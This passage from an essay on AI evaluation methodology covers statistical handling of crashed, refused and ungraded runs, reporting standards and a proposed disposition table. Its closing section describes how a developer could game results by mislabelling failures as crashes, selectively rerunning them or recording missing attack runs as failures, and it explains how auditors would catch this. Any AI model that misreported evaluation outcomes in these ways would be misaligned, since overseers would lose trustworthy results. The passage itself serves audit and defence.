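The first equation predicts the outcome Yᵢ from recorded facts Xᵢ, such as difficulty. The second predicts Dᵢ, the run's tendency to yield a grade, from recorded facts Zᵢ. The evaluator sees Yᵢ only if Dᵢ is above zero. Uᵢ and Vᵢ represent unrecorded factors. If Uᵢ and Vᵢ are correlated, runs that are unusually likely to yield a grade also tend to have unusually good or bad outcomes, and the results are missing not at random.

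Heckman assumed that U and V follow a joint normal distribution, with V scaled to have a variance of 1. The average outcome of the graded runs is then

E(Yᵢ | graded) = Xᵢβ + ρσ × λ(Zᵢγ)

where ρ is the correlation between U and V, σ is the standard deviation of U, and λ(z) = φ(z)/Φ(z), the normal density divided by the cumulative normal probability. λ is large for runs that were unlikely to get a grade. Selection bias therefore works like an omitted variable. The analyst first estimates γ from the pattern of graded and missing runs, then calculates λ for each graded run and adds it to the regression for Y.

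The second step is weak when X and Z contain the same variables, because λ is then only a curved function of those variables. Suppose graded runs on hard items score poorly. Hard items may lower scores, or the few hard runs that survive may be unrepresentative, and the correction can separate these explanations only by relying on the exact shape of the normal curve. Puhani (2000), in *The Heckman Correction for Sample Selection and Its Critique*, concluded that an ordinary regression on the observed cases is more robust than the correction when λ is too strongly correlated with the other variables.

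A study of dairy cows shows how fragile a selection model's result can be. Researchers wanted two years of milk yields from 107 cows, but 27 developed mastitis and had no usable yield for the second year. Fitting a selection model produced evidence that the yields were missing not at random. According to the National Research Council, the evidence disappeared when a later analyst removed two unusual cows with complete records. Replacing the normal distribution with one that allows more extreme values had a similar effect.

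### What could affect grading but not passing?

The model is more reliable if Z includes a variable that affects whether a run gets a grade but not whether it would pass. Economists call this an exclusion restriction. *Using interviewer random effects to remove selection bias from HIV prevalence estimates* used the survey interviewer's identity as this variable. Some interviewers persuade more people to take an HIV test than others do, but an interviewer cannot change whether someone has HIV. The study also used a version of the model for yes-or-no outcomes, which would suit pass-or-fail runs.

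The two servers in the earlier example work the same way. Each received a random half of the runs. Server 1 graded 90 of its 100 runs, with 50 passes, and server 2 graded 60 of its 100, with 40 passes. If server 1 can grade everything that server 2 can, its extra 30 grades come from the kind of run that server 2 loses. Of those 30, 10 passed, compared with 40 of the 60 that server 2 graded. These real outcomes are evidence that the runs server 2 loses pass less often than the ones it grades.

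Estimating the true score still requires an assumption about the ten runs that even server 1 lost. If one in three of those would also have passed, the true score is 53%. Under the normal selection model, the pass rate keeps falling as runs get harder to grade, and the estimate is about 51%. Both estimates fall within the 50% to 60% range that the random split supports without either assumption.

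Real servers may not qualify, however. If they differ in memory, they can affect whether a run passes as well as whether it is graded, as in Anthropic's Terminal-Bench experiment. A better candidate is a setting the agent cannot notice or use, such as how many times the harness tries to reconnect to a saved session after the network drops.

API outages are more likely to interrupt long runs, including those of stuck agents, so the interrupted runs are not a random sample. If the harness starts runs in random order and almost every run lasts more than, say, five minutes, the selection model could instead use whether an outage began within five minutes of a run's start. This still fails if the service is also slow around an outage and the delay makes surviving runs time out.

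*Lee Bounds with a Continuous Treatment in Sample Selection* (2024) notes that it is hard to find a credible variable that affects whether an outcome is recorded but not the outcome itself. *Point-Identifying Semiparametric Sample Selection Models with No Excluded Variable* (2025) shows how to do without one if at least one recorded variable is continuous, but it replaces the exclusion restriction with other assumptions about the form of the equations. DiNardo, Matsudaira and colleagues (2021), in *A Practical Proactive Proposal for Dealing with Attrition*, suggest creating the variable in advance by randomly assigning some participants to more intensive follow-up. Evaluators control the harness, so they could do this with very little effort by randomizing its reconnection settings.

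### Pattern-mixture models

With R again marking whether a run has a grade, a selection model describes the outcomes first and then how they affect the chance of a grade. A pattern-mixture model splits the same joint probability the other way:

Selection model: P(Y, R) = P(Y) × P(R | Y)

Pattern-mixture model: P(Y, R) = P(R) × P(Y | R)

The second line requires the pass rate among graded runs, which the evaluator knows, and the pass rate among missing runs, which the evaluator must assume. The sensitivity curve in the previous section is a simple pattern-mixture model. With the difficulty ratings, the evaluator could start from the weighted estimate and assume that missing runs have a pass rate 10 percentage points lower than graded runs of the same difficulty. Since a quarter of the runs are missing, this assumption lowers the score by 2.5 points, from 52.7% to 50.2%.

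Changing the assumption about the missing runs does not change the fit to the graded runs, so it is clear that the assumption does not come from the data. The assumption is also easier to discuss than a selection model's correlation, ρ. An engineer who has read the crash logs may have a view on whether half of the crashed runs would have passed, but probably not on whether ρ is 0.3. If a single estimate is necessary, the evaluator can assign probabilities to different pass rates for the missing runs and average over them, which makes the estimate an explicit mixture of data and opinion.

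### Items the model would answer either way

An evaluator may want to compare two conditions that change which items the model answers. For example, the evaluator might give a model 100 biology items with a standard prompt, then the same items with a prompt that describes the user as a licensed researcher.

| | Standard prompt | Researcher prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Answered | 60 | 90 |
| Passed | 36 | 45 |
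| Pass rate on answered items | 60% | 50% |
| Pass rate on the 60 items answered under both | 60% (36) | 65% (39) |

On the items it answers under both prompts, the model does slightly better with the researcher prompt. Its overall pass rate is lower with that prompt only because it answers 30 more items and passes 6 of them.

Those 60 items are a principal stratum, a group defined by what would happen under both conditions. The National Research Council gives the example of trials of HIV vaccines that aim to reduce the amount of virus in people who become infected. The people infected despite a vaccine may have weaker immune systems than those infected after a placebo. Researchers therefore want to compare people who would have been infected whether they received the vaccine or the placebo, but each person receives only one, so researchers can't identify them.

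An AI evaluator can run the same item under both conditions, which makes the group much easier to identify. Refusals vary between runs, though, so identifying the group reliably takes several attempts per item. If the evaluator had used a different random set of 100 items for each prompt, the overlap would be unknown. Even if the researcher prompt never causes a refusal, its pass rate on the 60 items could be anywhere from 25% (15 of the 45 passes) to 75% (all 45).

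The comparison leaves out items that the model refuses under either prompt, and those may be the most important items in a test of dangerous capabilities.

### Item response models

Leaderboards have gaps when not every model has attempted every item. Item response models, which come from educational testing, estimate the ability of each model and the difficulty of each item together. In the simplest version, the Rasch model, which *Identity-Link IRT for Label-Free LLM Evaluation* (2025) sets out, model i passes item j with probability P, where

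log(P / (1 − P)) = θᵢ − bⱼ

Here θᵢ is the model's ability and bⱼ is the item's difficulty. If they are equal, the model has a 50% chance of passing. If the difficulty exceeds the ability by 2 units, the chance falls to 12%. The ability estimate accounts for the difficulty of the items a model attempted, so skipping hard items does not automatically raise its rank.

*Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) uses a statistical model of this family to combine results from two leaderboards on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Of the 6,544 language model entries, 6,465 appear only on the first leaderboard, 57 only on the second, and 22 on both. With so few shared entries, there is little direct evidence of whether a language model would get the same ability estimate from each leaderboard.

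*Coresets Before Score Sets* (2026) used a related method to fill gaps in a table of scores for 18 models on 61,498 prompts. Of about 1.1 million entries, 47,521 (4.3%) were missing, partly because some models were no longer available. The researchers trained a predictor on the observed scores and filled the gaps with its predictions. For models held out of the training, they used each model's own average instead, which assumes that its missing results were like the rest. The share of missing results could be much higher for a single model than the overall 4.3%. If all the gaps belonged to one model, it would be missing 77% of its results.

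Predictions of a model's score on items it refused rely on its results on other items. If the method represents ability as a single number, strong results in mathematics raise the predicted score on refused virology items, even if the model is weak in virology. Qu and colleagues list the use of a single dimension as a limitation of their method.

Their simulation tested how well such methods work when results are missing. For each setting, they generated 50 datasets in which 1,000 simulated models answered 1,000 items, then removed results in one of three ways.

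| Type of missingness | How they removed results |
|---|---|
| Completely at random | Deleted entries by chance, from none to 80% of the table |
| At random | Made deletion more likely toward the later rows and columns of the table |
| Not at random | Chose some items at random and deleted every wrong answer to them |

The study plots the methods' errors without listing the values. Under the first two types of missing data, every method became less accurate as more results went missing. Most were about equally accurate, but the software package py-irt did consistently worse. Under the third type, the widely used package mirt failed to produce any estimates, even when relatively few results were missing, while the study's own method still recovered the models' ranking well.

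That last result offers limited reassurance because the deletion rule treated every model alike. Suppose all items are equally hard and wrong answers are missing on 30% of them. Models that truly score 30%, 50% and 80% then have complete-case scores of 38%, 59% and 85%. All three scores are too high, but the order is right. If only the second model's wrong answers are missing, it scores 59% and overtakes a model that truly scores 55%. Safety refusals are closer to the second case because models differ greatly in what they refuse.

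The artificial answers also came from the same type of equation that the methods fit. More fundamentally, a simulation can measure errors only because the researchers know the answers they deleted. The simulation shows how a method performs under a chosen deletion rule, but not which rule applies in a real evaluation.

### Collecting some of the missing results

For model A, the methods that assume data are missing at random all give 52.7%, but their agreement is not independent evidence because they share that assumption. Real results from the missing runs would provide independent evidence, and a random sample of the 50 is enough.

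Suppose the evaluator randomly picks 20 of the 50 missing runs and resumes them with more memory, more time and safeguards off, and 6 pass. The estimated pass rate for all 50 is then 30%, or 15 passes. Adding these to the 90 passes among the graded runs gives a score of 105 / 200, or 52.5%. Because only 20 of the 50 were sampled, this score has a 95% margin of error of about 4 percentage points. That is narrower than the worst-case range of 45% to 70%, and it doesn't require assuming that the missing runs resemble the graded ones.

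Survey researchers have used this design, called double sampling, since the 1940s. They mailed a cheap questionnaire, then interviewed a random sample of those who didn't reply. *Combining Double Sampling and Bounds to Address Nonignorable Missing Outcomes* (Coppock, Gerber and colleagues, 2017) extends the design to cases where some people in the follow-up sample don't respond either. If 4 of the 20 resumed runs crash again and 5 of the other 16 pass, between 25% and 45% of the sample would have passed. The overall score is then between 51% and 56%, before sampling error. The range is only 5 points wide because the missing runs are one-fifth of a sample that represents a quarter of all runs.

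The follow-up sample of missing runs has to be random, because an evaluator who picks the runs that need the least compute to finish will mostly learn about short ones. *Double sampling for informatively missing data* (2022) adds that the follow-up must not exclude any type of missing case, and that the design is easiest to justify when the second attempt uses a different method from the first. If an evaluator repeats crashed runs in the same container, the same runs may be lost again.

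The follow-up must also leave the outcome unchanged, which Coppock and colleagues call outcome stability. Extra time is acceptable if the estimand is what the model can do with no time limit, but not if it is what the model does within an hour. Restarting from scratch can break the assumption even with the right resources. In the earlier example of 1,000 attempts, all 200 crashed runs had used the memory-heavy approach, which passes 80% of the time. If fresh attempts on a machine that never crashes replaced those runs, only half would use that approach and 60% would pass, giving an overall score of 56% instead of the true 60%. The evaluator should resume the sampled runs from a saved state or, if that is impossible, rerun the whole test on the larger machine.

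Unlike outside testers, a developer can switch off its own model's filters. On SRE Bench, filters blocked 195 of Fable 5.1's attempts, so its underlying ability could be anywhere between 11% and 85%. If Anthropic resumed a random 40 of those attempts with the filters off, and all 40 produced a grade, the uncertainty from the blocks would shrink to about 10 percentage points either way.

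## Reporting standards for missing and excluded results

Readers can calculate a worst-case range only if the evaluator states how many runs it planned, how many were graded and what happened to the rest. Medical journals have asked for the equivalent counts in clinical trials since the 1990s. Standards for AI evaluation include some of these counts but mostly omit runs that crashed or never reached a grader.

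### Rules from clinical trials

Many medical journals expect authors to follow CONSORT, a set of guidelines for reporting randomized trials. Its best-known part is a flow diagram that shows how many people in each treatment group were assigned to the treatment, how many received it and how many were included in the main analysis, with reasons for any losses. Under the 2025 version, authors should also report how they handled missing data.

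The CONSORT flow diagram makes it obvious if one group lost far more people than the other, but CONSORT doesn't specify how to count people who left or require a worst-case range. Because patients can't restart a trial, the diagram also has no box for repeat attempts, but an evaluator can rerun a crashed agent any number of times.

Under ICH E9(R1), a 2019 guideline for drug trials from the International Council for Harmonisation, researchers should define the estimand (the quantity they want to estimate) in advance, including how they will treat intercurrent events. These are events after treatment starts that change what the outcome means or prevent it from existing, such as a patient switching drugs. The guideline does not discuss AI, but each of its five strategies for handling these events has a close counterpart in AI evaluation.

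| Strategy | In a drug trial | In an AI evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment policy | Use the patient's outcome even after a switch to another drug | Grade the answer the user received, even if a fallback model wrote it |
| Hypothetical | Estimate the outcome if the patient had not switched | Estimate how the model would have done without the crash or block |
| Composite | Count the switch as a bad outcome | Count a refusal or timeout as a failure |
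| While on treatment | Use the results up to the switch | Grade the work the agent had done when time ran out |
| Principal stratum | Compare patients who would not have switched under either treatment | Compare items the model would answer under either prompt |

The guideline separates intercurrent events from missing data. If the estimand counts a timeout as a failure, a run that times out has a result and is not missing data. But if a disk fault destroys the result of a finished run, that result is missing under any strategy for handling intercurrent events.

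ICH E9(R1) also asks for sensitivity analyses but leaves the choice of strategy to the researchers. In the 200-run example, one evaluator could therefore report 45% using the composite strategy, while another could report 60% using the hypothetical strategy.

### What AI standards ask for

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, propose 28 criteria for reporting benchmark tests of chemical and biological capabilities. A developer should state how many items it used, how many the full test contains and how it chose the subset. It should also state the number of runs, the active safeguards and, where relevant, the number of items the model refused. Outsiders can use the criteria to grade a developer's report. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three reports from spring 2025 against the criteria.

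None of STREAM's 28 criteria covers runs that crashed, timed out or never got a grade. In one of its examples of good reporting, three experts grade each answer and exclude it if they cannot agree, which removes 7% of the responses. In another, a score below 60% is strong evidence that the model lacks a dangerous ability. If both examples described the same test, a model that scored 58% on the remaining responses could have scored anywhere from 54% to 61% on all of them. The report would meet the standard without mentioning that the excluded answers could change the conclusion.

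The Agentic Benchmark Checklist covers the design of tasks and grading rules, as well as developers' disclosure of known limitations, but it does not cover whether the grader ran. As Liu points out, a benchmark can pass the checklist even if its leaderboard stores ungraded episodes as failures.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released a draft of its voluntary guidance, AI 800-2, in January 2026. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the draft covers how to choose benchmarks, run them, and analyze and report the results. It deals only with automated benchmarks, and NIST expects to write guidelines for other kinds of evaluation.

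*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, builds on the NIST draft. The network, whose ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union, asks evaluators to keep full logs, record whether safeguards were on, and label each run as debugging, development or final. If evaluators find a fault, they should document it and decide whether to rerun the affected part.

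The network's document does not say how to count a run that ended in an error or has no grade. Its advice to read transcripts, particularly those of failed runs, could also lead to the one-sided search for faults described earlier, although its recommended automated scans for cheating would partly offset this.

*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) proposes more detailed records that separate whether an agent attempted a task, technically completed it, completed it within policy, and had the result verified by an outside check. These records would show when an agent broke the rules to finish a task, but they would omit planned runs that never started because they begin with attempts.

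Masters and colleagues describe a "drops manifest", a list of the records that went into a score and the filters and exclusions applied to them. Liu's simpler proposal is to print the graded fraction in every cell of a leaderboard.

### A proposed standard

The standard proposed here combines these ideas and fills some of the gaps.

| What the evaluator should do | Where the idea comes from |
|---|---|
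| Fix the estimand and exclusion rules before seeing results | ICH E9(R1) and the International Network |
| Account for every planned run in a disposition table | CONSORT, with new categories for AI runs |
| Give the graded fraction for each model | Liu |
| Count model refusals, provider blocks and fallbacks separately | New, but STREAM asks for refusals |
| Apply the same rerun rule to every model, and count the reruns | New as a general requirement |
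| List the removed items and the reasons | Terminal-Bench, which gives counts by reason and links to full details |
| Give the score under at least two treatments of missing runs, with the worst-case range | New as a general requirement |
| Name the version of the grading code | Liu |
| Publish the logs, or let an auditor read them if they are hazardous | Masters and colleagues and McCaslin and colleagues |

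The parts marked as new have precedents in individual evaluations. Vals AI published Fable 5's scores both with fallback and with refusals counted as failures, and Olieslagers and colleagues set a rerun rule for each type of fault.

The International Network describes preregistration as agreeing on the experiments and a draft of the report before the evaluator sets up the model for testing. Including an empty disposition table in that draft is a good way to check the exclusion rules, because every row needs a rule. Most large evaluations will still produce unforeseen cases, and the evaluator should then write a new rule, date it, and report the score with and without it.

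A fair rule for rerunning tests relies on evidence unrelated to the grade, such as an error code from the host machine, and applies to passes as well as failures. The report should also state the number of reruns, because the final results look complete whether or not any tests were rerun.

The version of the grading code matters even when developers document a change well. τ²-bench's developers announced a fix to the grading of its banking tasks and published the scores before and after. According to Liu, the fix reversed 4 of the 136 pairwise orderings of models and moved Gemini 3 Flash from ninth place to a tie for fifth. If someone compared one model's old score with another's new score, the difference could therefore reflect the change in grading as well as the models themselves.

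Kirgis and colleagues recommend logging the grader's input, rubric and decision so that an auditor could confirm that each grade is real. Liu adds that corrections should go in a file inside the log archive, because a notice on a website doesn't reach people who have already downloaded the data.

### The disposition table for the 200-run example

Suppose that all 15 refusals in the 200-run example came from the model itself. As in the section on bounds, a host machine's reboot caused 10 of the 20 crashes. The evaluator did not rerun anything or remove any items.

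| How the run ended | Runs | Passes | Failures | No grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finished and graded | 150 | 90 | 60 | 0 |
| Finished, but the grader did not run | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Model refusal | 15 | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| Provider block with no fallback | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fallback model answered | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Timeout | 15 | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| Crash caused by a host reboot | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Crash with no known cause | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
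| Never started | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Excluded after grading | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All planned runs | 200 | 90 | 60 | 50 |

Each planned run appears in exactly one row, so the rows must add up to 200. The rows with zeros are worth printing because, without them, readers could not tell whether the evaluator found no provider blocks or never looked for any.

The table supports this statement:

> Model A passed 90 of 200 planned runs. That is 45% if refusals, timeouts and crashes count as failures, and 60% of the 150 graded runs. With no refusals, crashes or time limit, model A could have passed anywhere from 45% to 70% of the 200 runs, so this test does not show whether it is better than model B, which passed 55%.

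The range covers only these 200 runs. For a claim about similar tasks in general, the evaluator should use the interval of 39% to 75%, which also allows for sampling error. In a test of attacks, a cautious report would give the 70% figure first.

If a recorded variable is strongly related to whether grades are missing, the evaluator should add a second table that breaks the counts down by that variable. For example, with the difficulty ratings from the section on weighting, model A has grades for 95% of the easy runs but only 55% of the hard ones. The overall graded fraction of 75% does not show this difference.

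### A short form for system cards

A system card can cover dozens of tests, so developers could put the full tables in an appendix and print one line next to each score:

> 45% (90 passed, 150 graded, 200 planned; 15 refusals, 15 timeouts, 20 crashes; range 45–70%).

The card also needs to list the safeguards, the grading code version and any removed items, but only once if they are the same for every test. When every run has a grade, "200 of 200 graded" is enough.

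The same form works for a model with a fallback. Vals AI's figures for Fable 5.1 on SRE Bench would be reported as "11% alone, 23% with fallback (262 attempts, 195 with fallback; range without blocks 11–85%)".

### When missing results rule out a ranking

The percentage of missing runs that could change a ranking depends on how far apart the models' scores are. Missing 2% of runs can reorder models that are less than a point apart, but models 40 points apart keep their order even when 25% of runs are missing.

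A better rule is to rank one model above another only if its lowest possible score is higher than the other's highest possible score. Let a be the share of planned runs that the leading model is recorded as passing, b the same share for the other model, and w the share of the other model's runs that are missing. The ranking holds if

a − b > w

The leading model's missing share doesn't appear because all of its missing runs are already counted as failures in a. To allow for sampling error as well, the gap must exceed w by more than the margin of error on the difference.

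Model B passed 55% of its planned runs. Model A passed 45%, but another 25% of its planned runs are missing, so its full score could be anywhere from 45% to 70%. Because that range extends both below and above 55%, the evaluator cannot rank either model first.

The rule also handles uneven losses, which can make one of two equally good models look better. Suppose models C and D would each pass 60 of 100 runs, but C loses 2 runs and D loses 12, and all the lost runs would have failed.

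| | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| Passes | 60 | 60 |
| Graded runs | 98 | 88 |
| Complete-case score | 61% | 68% |
| Worst-case range | 60% to 62% | 60% to 72% |

Model D appears to lead by 7 points only because more of its failures are missing from the graded results. The ranges overlap, so the models are tied under the rule. A large difference between models in the fraction of runs graded is therefore a reason to investigate before publishing, even if both have enough graded runs for a precise score.

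When two ranges overlap, other evidence may still support a ranking. The evaluator could read the crash logs or resume a random sample of the missing runs. If the ranking depends on an assumption, such as that most of the timed-out runs would have failed, the leaderboard should state that assumption next to the result.

When models with overlapping score ranges count as tied, a leaderboard cannot always rank them in a single column. Suppose three models have ranges of 70–75%, 66–71% and 62–67%. The first ties with the second, and the second ties with the third, but the first scores clearly higher than the third. Printing the ranges avoids this problem and lets readers compare any two models.

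A claim that a dangerous capability is absent requires the upper limit on the success rate to stay below the claimed threshold even when every missing attempt is counted as a success.

### Counting runs automatically

A harness can produce most of the disposition table by keeping one record for each planned run:

1. Before the first run starts, create a record for every combination of model, item and attempt, with the status "planned".
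2. Update the status when the run starts and again when it ends. If the run needs a rerun, add a new attempt to the record without deleting the old one.
3. Save the provider's reason for ending each reply and the name of the model that wrote it, so that blocks and fallbacks are visible.
4. Let only the grader set the status to "graded", and save its version and decision.
5. Count the records by status, and print the score only if the counts add up to the number of planned runs.

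The first step catches runs that never start. The fourth step would have caught the ungraded episodes on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, because an agent that exits early would have kept the status "finished". A run that matches no category should stay "unknown" and count as missing rather than be scored as zero.

Masters and colleagues built a similar record into Ergon, an open-source tool for training and testing agents. Ergon treats a failure as a change in a run's status, so an error cannot bypass the log.

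Existing software handles errors in different ways. Masters and colleagues found that OpenAI Evals gives a fixed score to some grader replies it cannot interpret. Among training libraries, Verifiers turns an error in the scoring code into a score of zero, while part of TRL marks missing scores as "not a number". That marker doesn't settle how to count the run, but it lets someone find the missing score later.

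Inspect records most of what the table needs. By default, an error in one sample stops the whole evaluation. Masters and colleagues note that Inspect also shows errors for individual samples by default. If the evaluator tolerates some errors and the evaluation continues, the headline accuracy leaves out samples that ended in an error, as in the earlier four-sample example.

When a sample reaches a time, token or message limit, Inspect normally grades whatever the agent had done by then and records which limit stopped it, rather than treating the limit as an error. The headline accuracy therefore combines these samples with ones that finished normally, and the evaluator has to count the recorded errors and limits to separate them.

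Refusals are harder to count automatically. Kirgis and colleagues distinguish hard refusals, where the model says it will not do the task, from soft refusals, where it stops engaging without explanation. A search for phrases such as "I can't help" will miss soft refusals. The International Network suggests using a language model to scan transcripts and checking a representative sample of its labels against human judgement. Evaluators should state in the disposition table how they identified refusals, and put doubtful cases in a separate row.

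### Cost

Evaluators may object that they have too little time to classify every missing run. The International Network acknowledges that outside testers have limited resources and leaves open which practices they should prioritize.

The counts take little work once the harness keeps the records. Liu estimates that checks such as the graded fraction take a few lines of code each, and found the faults on two leaderboards in a few days without running any agents. Finding out why runs are missing takes longer, but is often unnecessary. If an evaluation loses 2 of 500 runs, the range of possible scores is only 0.4 points wide, and the evaluator can list both runs as "unknown". Evaluators should focus on cases where the missing runs could change a ranking or a safety decision.

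Storing full logs adds cost, but repeating an evaluation because its logs are gone is also expensive. Masters and colleagues cite estimates that the cost of evaluating frontier models has risen by a factor of 3 to 18 per year. Researchers can also use old logs to answer new safety questions. Masters and colleagues reanalyzed the public records of a tool-safety test and found that 20.6% of the responses certified as safe included a forbidden tool call.

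### Secrecy

Some logs would be dangerous to publish, such as a transcript in which a model gives correct steps for making a pathogen more harmful. Publishing the counts is rarely as dangerous, because knowing that a model refused 15 of 200 tasks does not help anyone make a weapon.

However, a detailed breakdown could help an attacker if it showed which subjects a provider's filter rarely blocks. In that case, the developer could publish only the totals and give the breakdown to an auditor.

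McCaslin and colleagues suggest that developers give hazardous details to an independent body, such as a government institute, and include a statement from that body in the public report. Bowen and colleagues also propose sharing the details with such a body.

For missing results, the statement should confirm that the auditor recalculated the disposition table from the logs, because merely receiving the logs would not show that the counts are right. The drops manifest can also help, because it records whether a published log is complete, redacted or restricted, and why.

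An auditor's statement is still weaker evidence than public logs, so the report should say who chose the auditor and whether the developer could have blocked the statement.

### Gaming the exclusion codes

A developer could improve a score by labelling ordinary failures as crashes. Suppose the developer of model A does this to 10 of the model's 60 failures. The developer could then leave those runs out or rerun them. The last column shows the result if three of the ten reruns pass.

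| | Honest codes | Ten failures labelled as crashes | The same ten, after reruns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes | 90 | 90 | 93 |
| Failures | 60 | 50 | 57 |
| Missing | 50 | 60 | 50 |
| Graded fraction | 75% | 70% | 75% |
| Complete-case score | 60% | 64% | 62% |
| Worst-case range | 45% to 70% | 45% to 75% | 46.5% to 71.5% |

False labels alone raise the complete-case score but not the bottom of the range, which depends only on the number of passes and planned runs. A developer who wants to claim that the model is capable therefore gains nothing from them if readers look at the bottom of the range. In a safety test, the top of the range gives the same protection. If the 200 runs were attacks and the developer labelled 10 successful ones as crashes, the top would stay at 70%.

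Reruns are a more serious loophole because they move the whole range and return the graded fraction to 75%, so the final counts look normal. The number of reruns is then the only public sign that something happened, and checking whether the reruns were justified requires the logs.

An auditor could check a random sample of the logs instead of reading all of them. In the second column, the developer reports 30 crashes, of which 10 are false. If the auditor reads a random 10 of the 30, the chance of seeing at least one false label is more than 99%. Borderline cases, such as a container that runs out of memory, are harder to judge than deliberately false labels. Rules written in advance leave less room to choose how these cases are classified, and the evaluator can also show the score with all of them classified the other way.

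A developer could also game a safety test by recording missing runs as failed attacks. If all 50 missing runs were recorded this way, the range would shrink to a single figure, 45%. The auditor can detect this by checking the log of every recorded failure for a decision from the grader.
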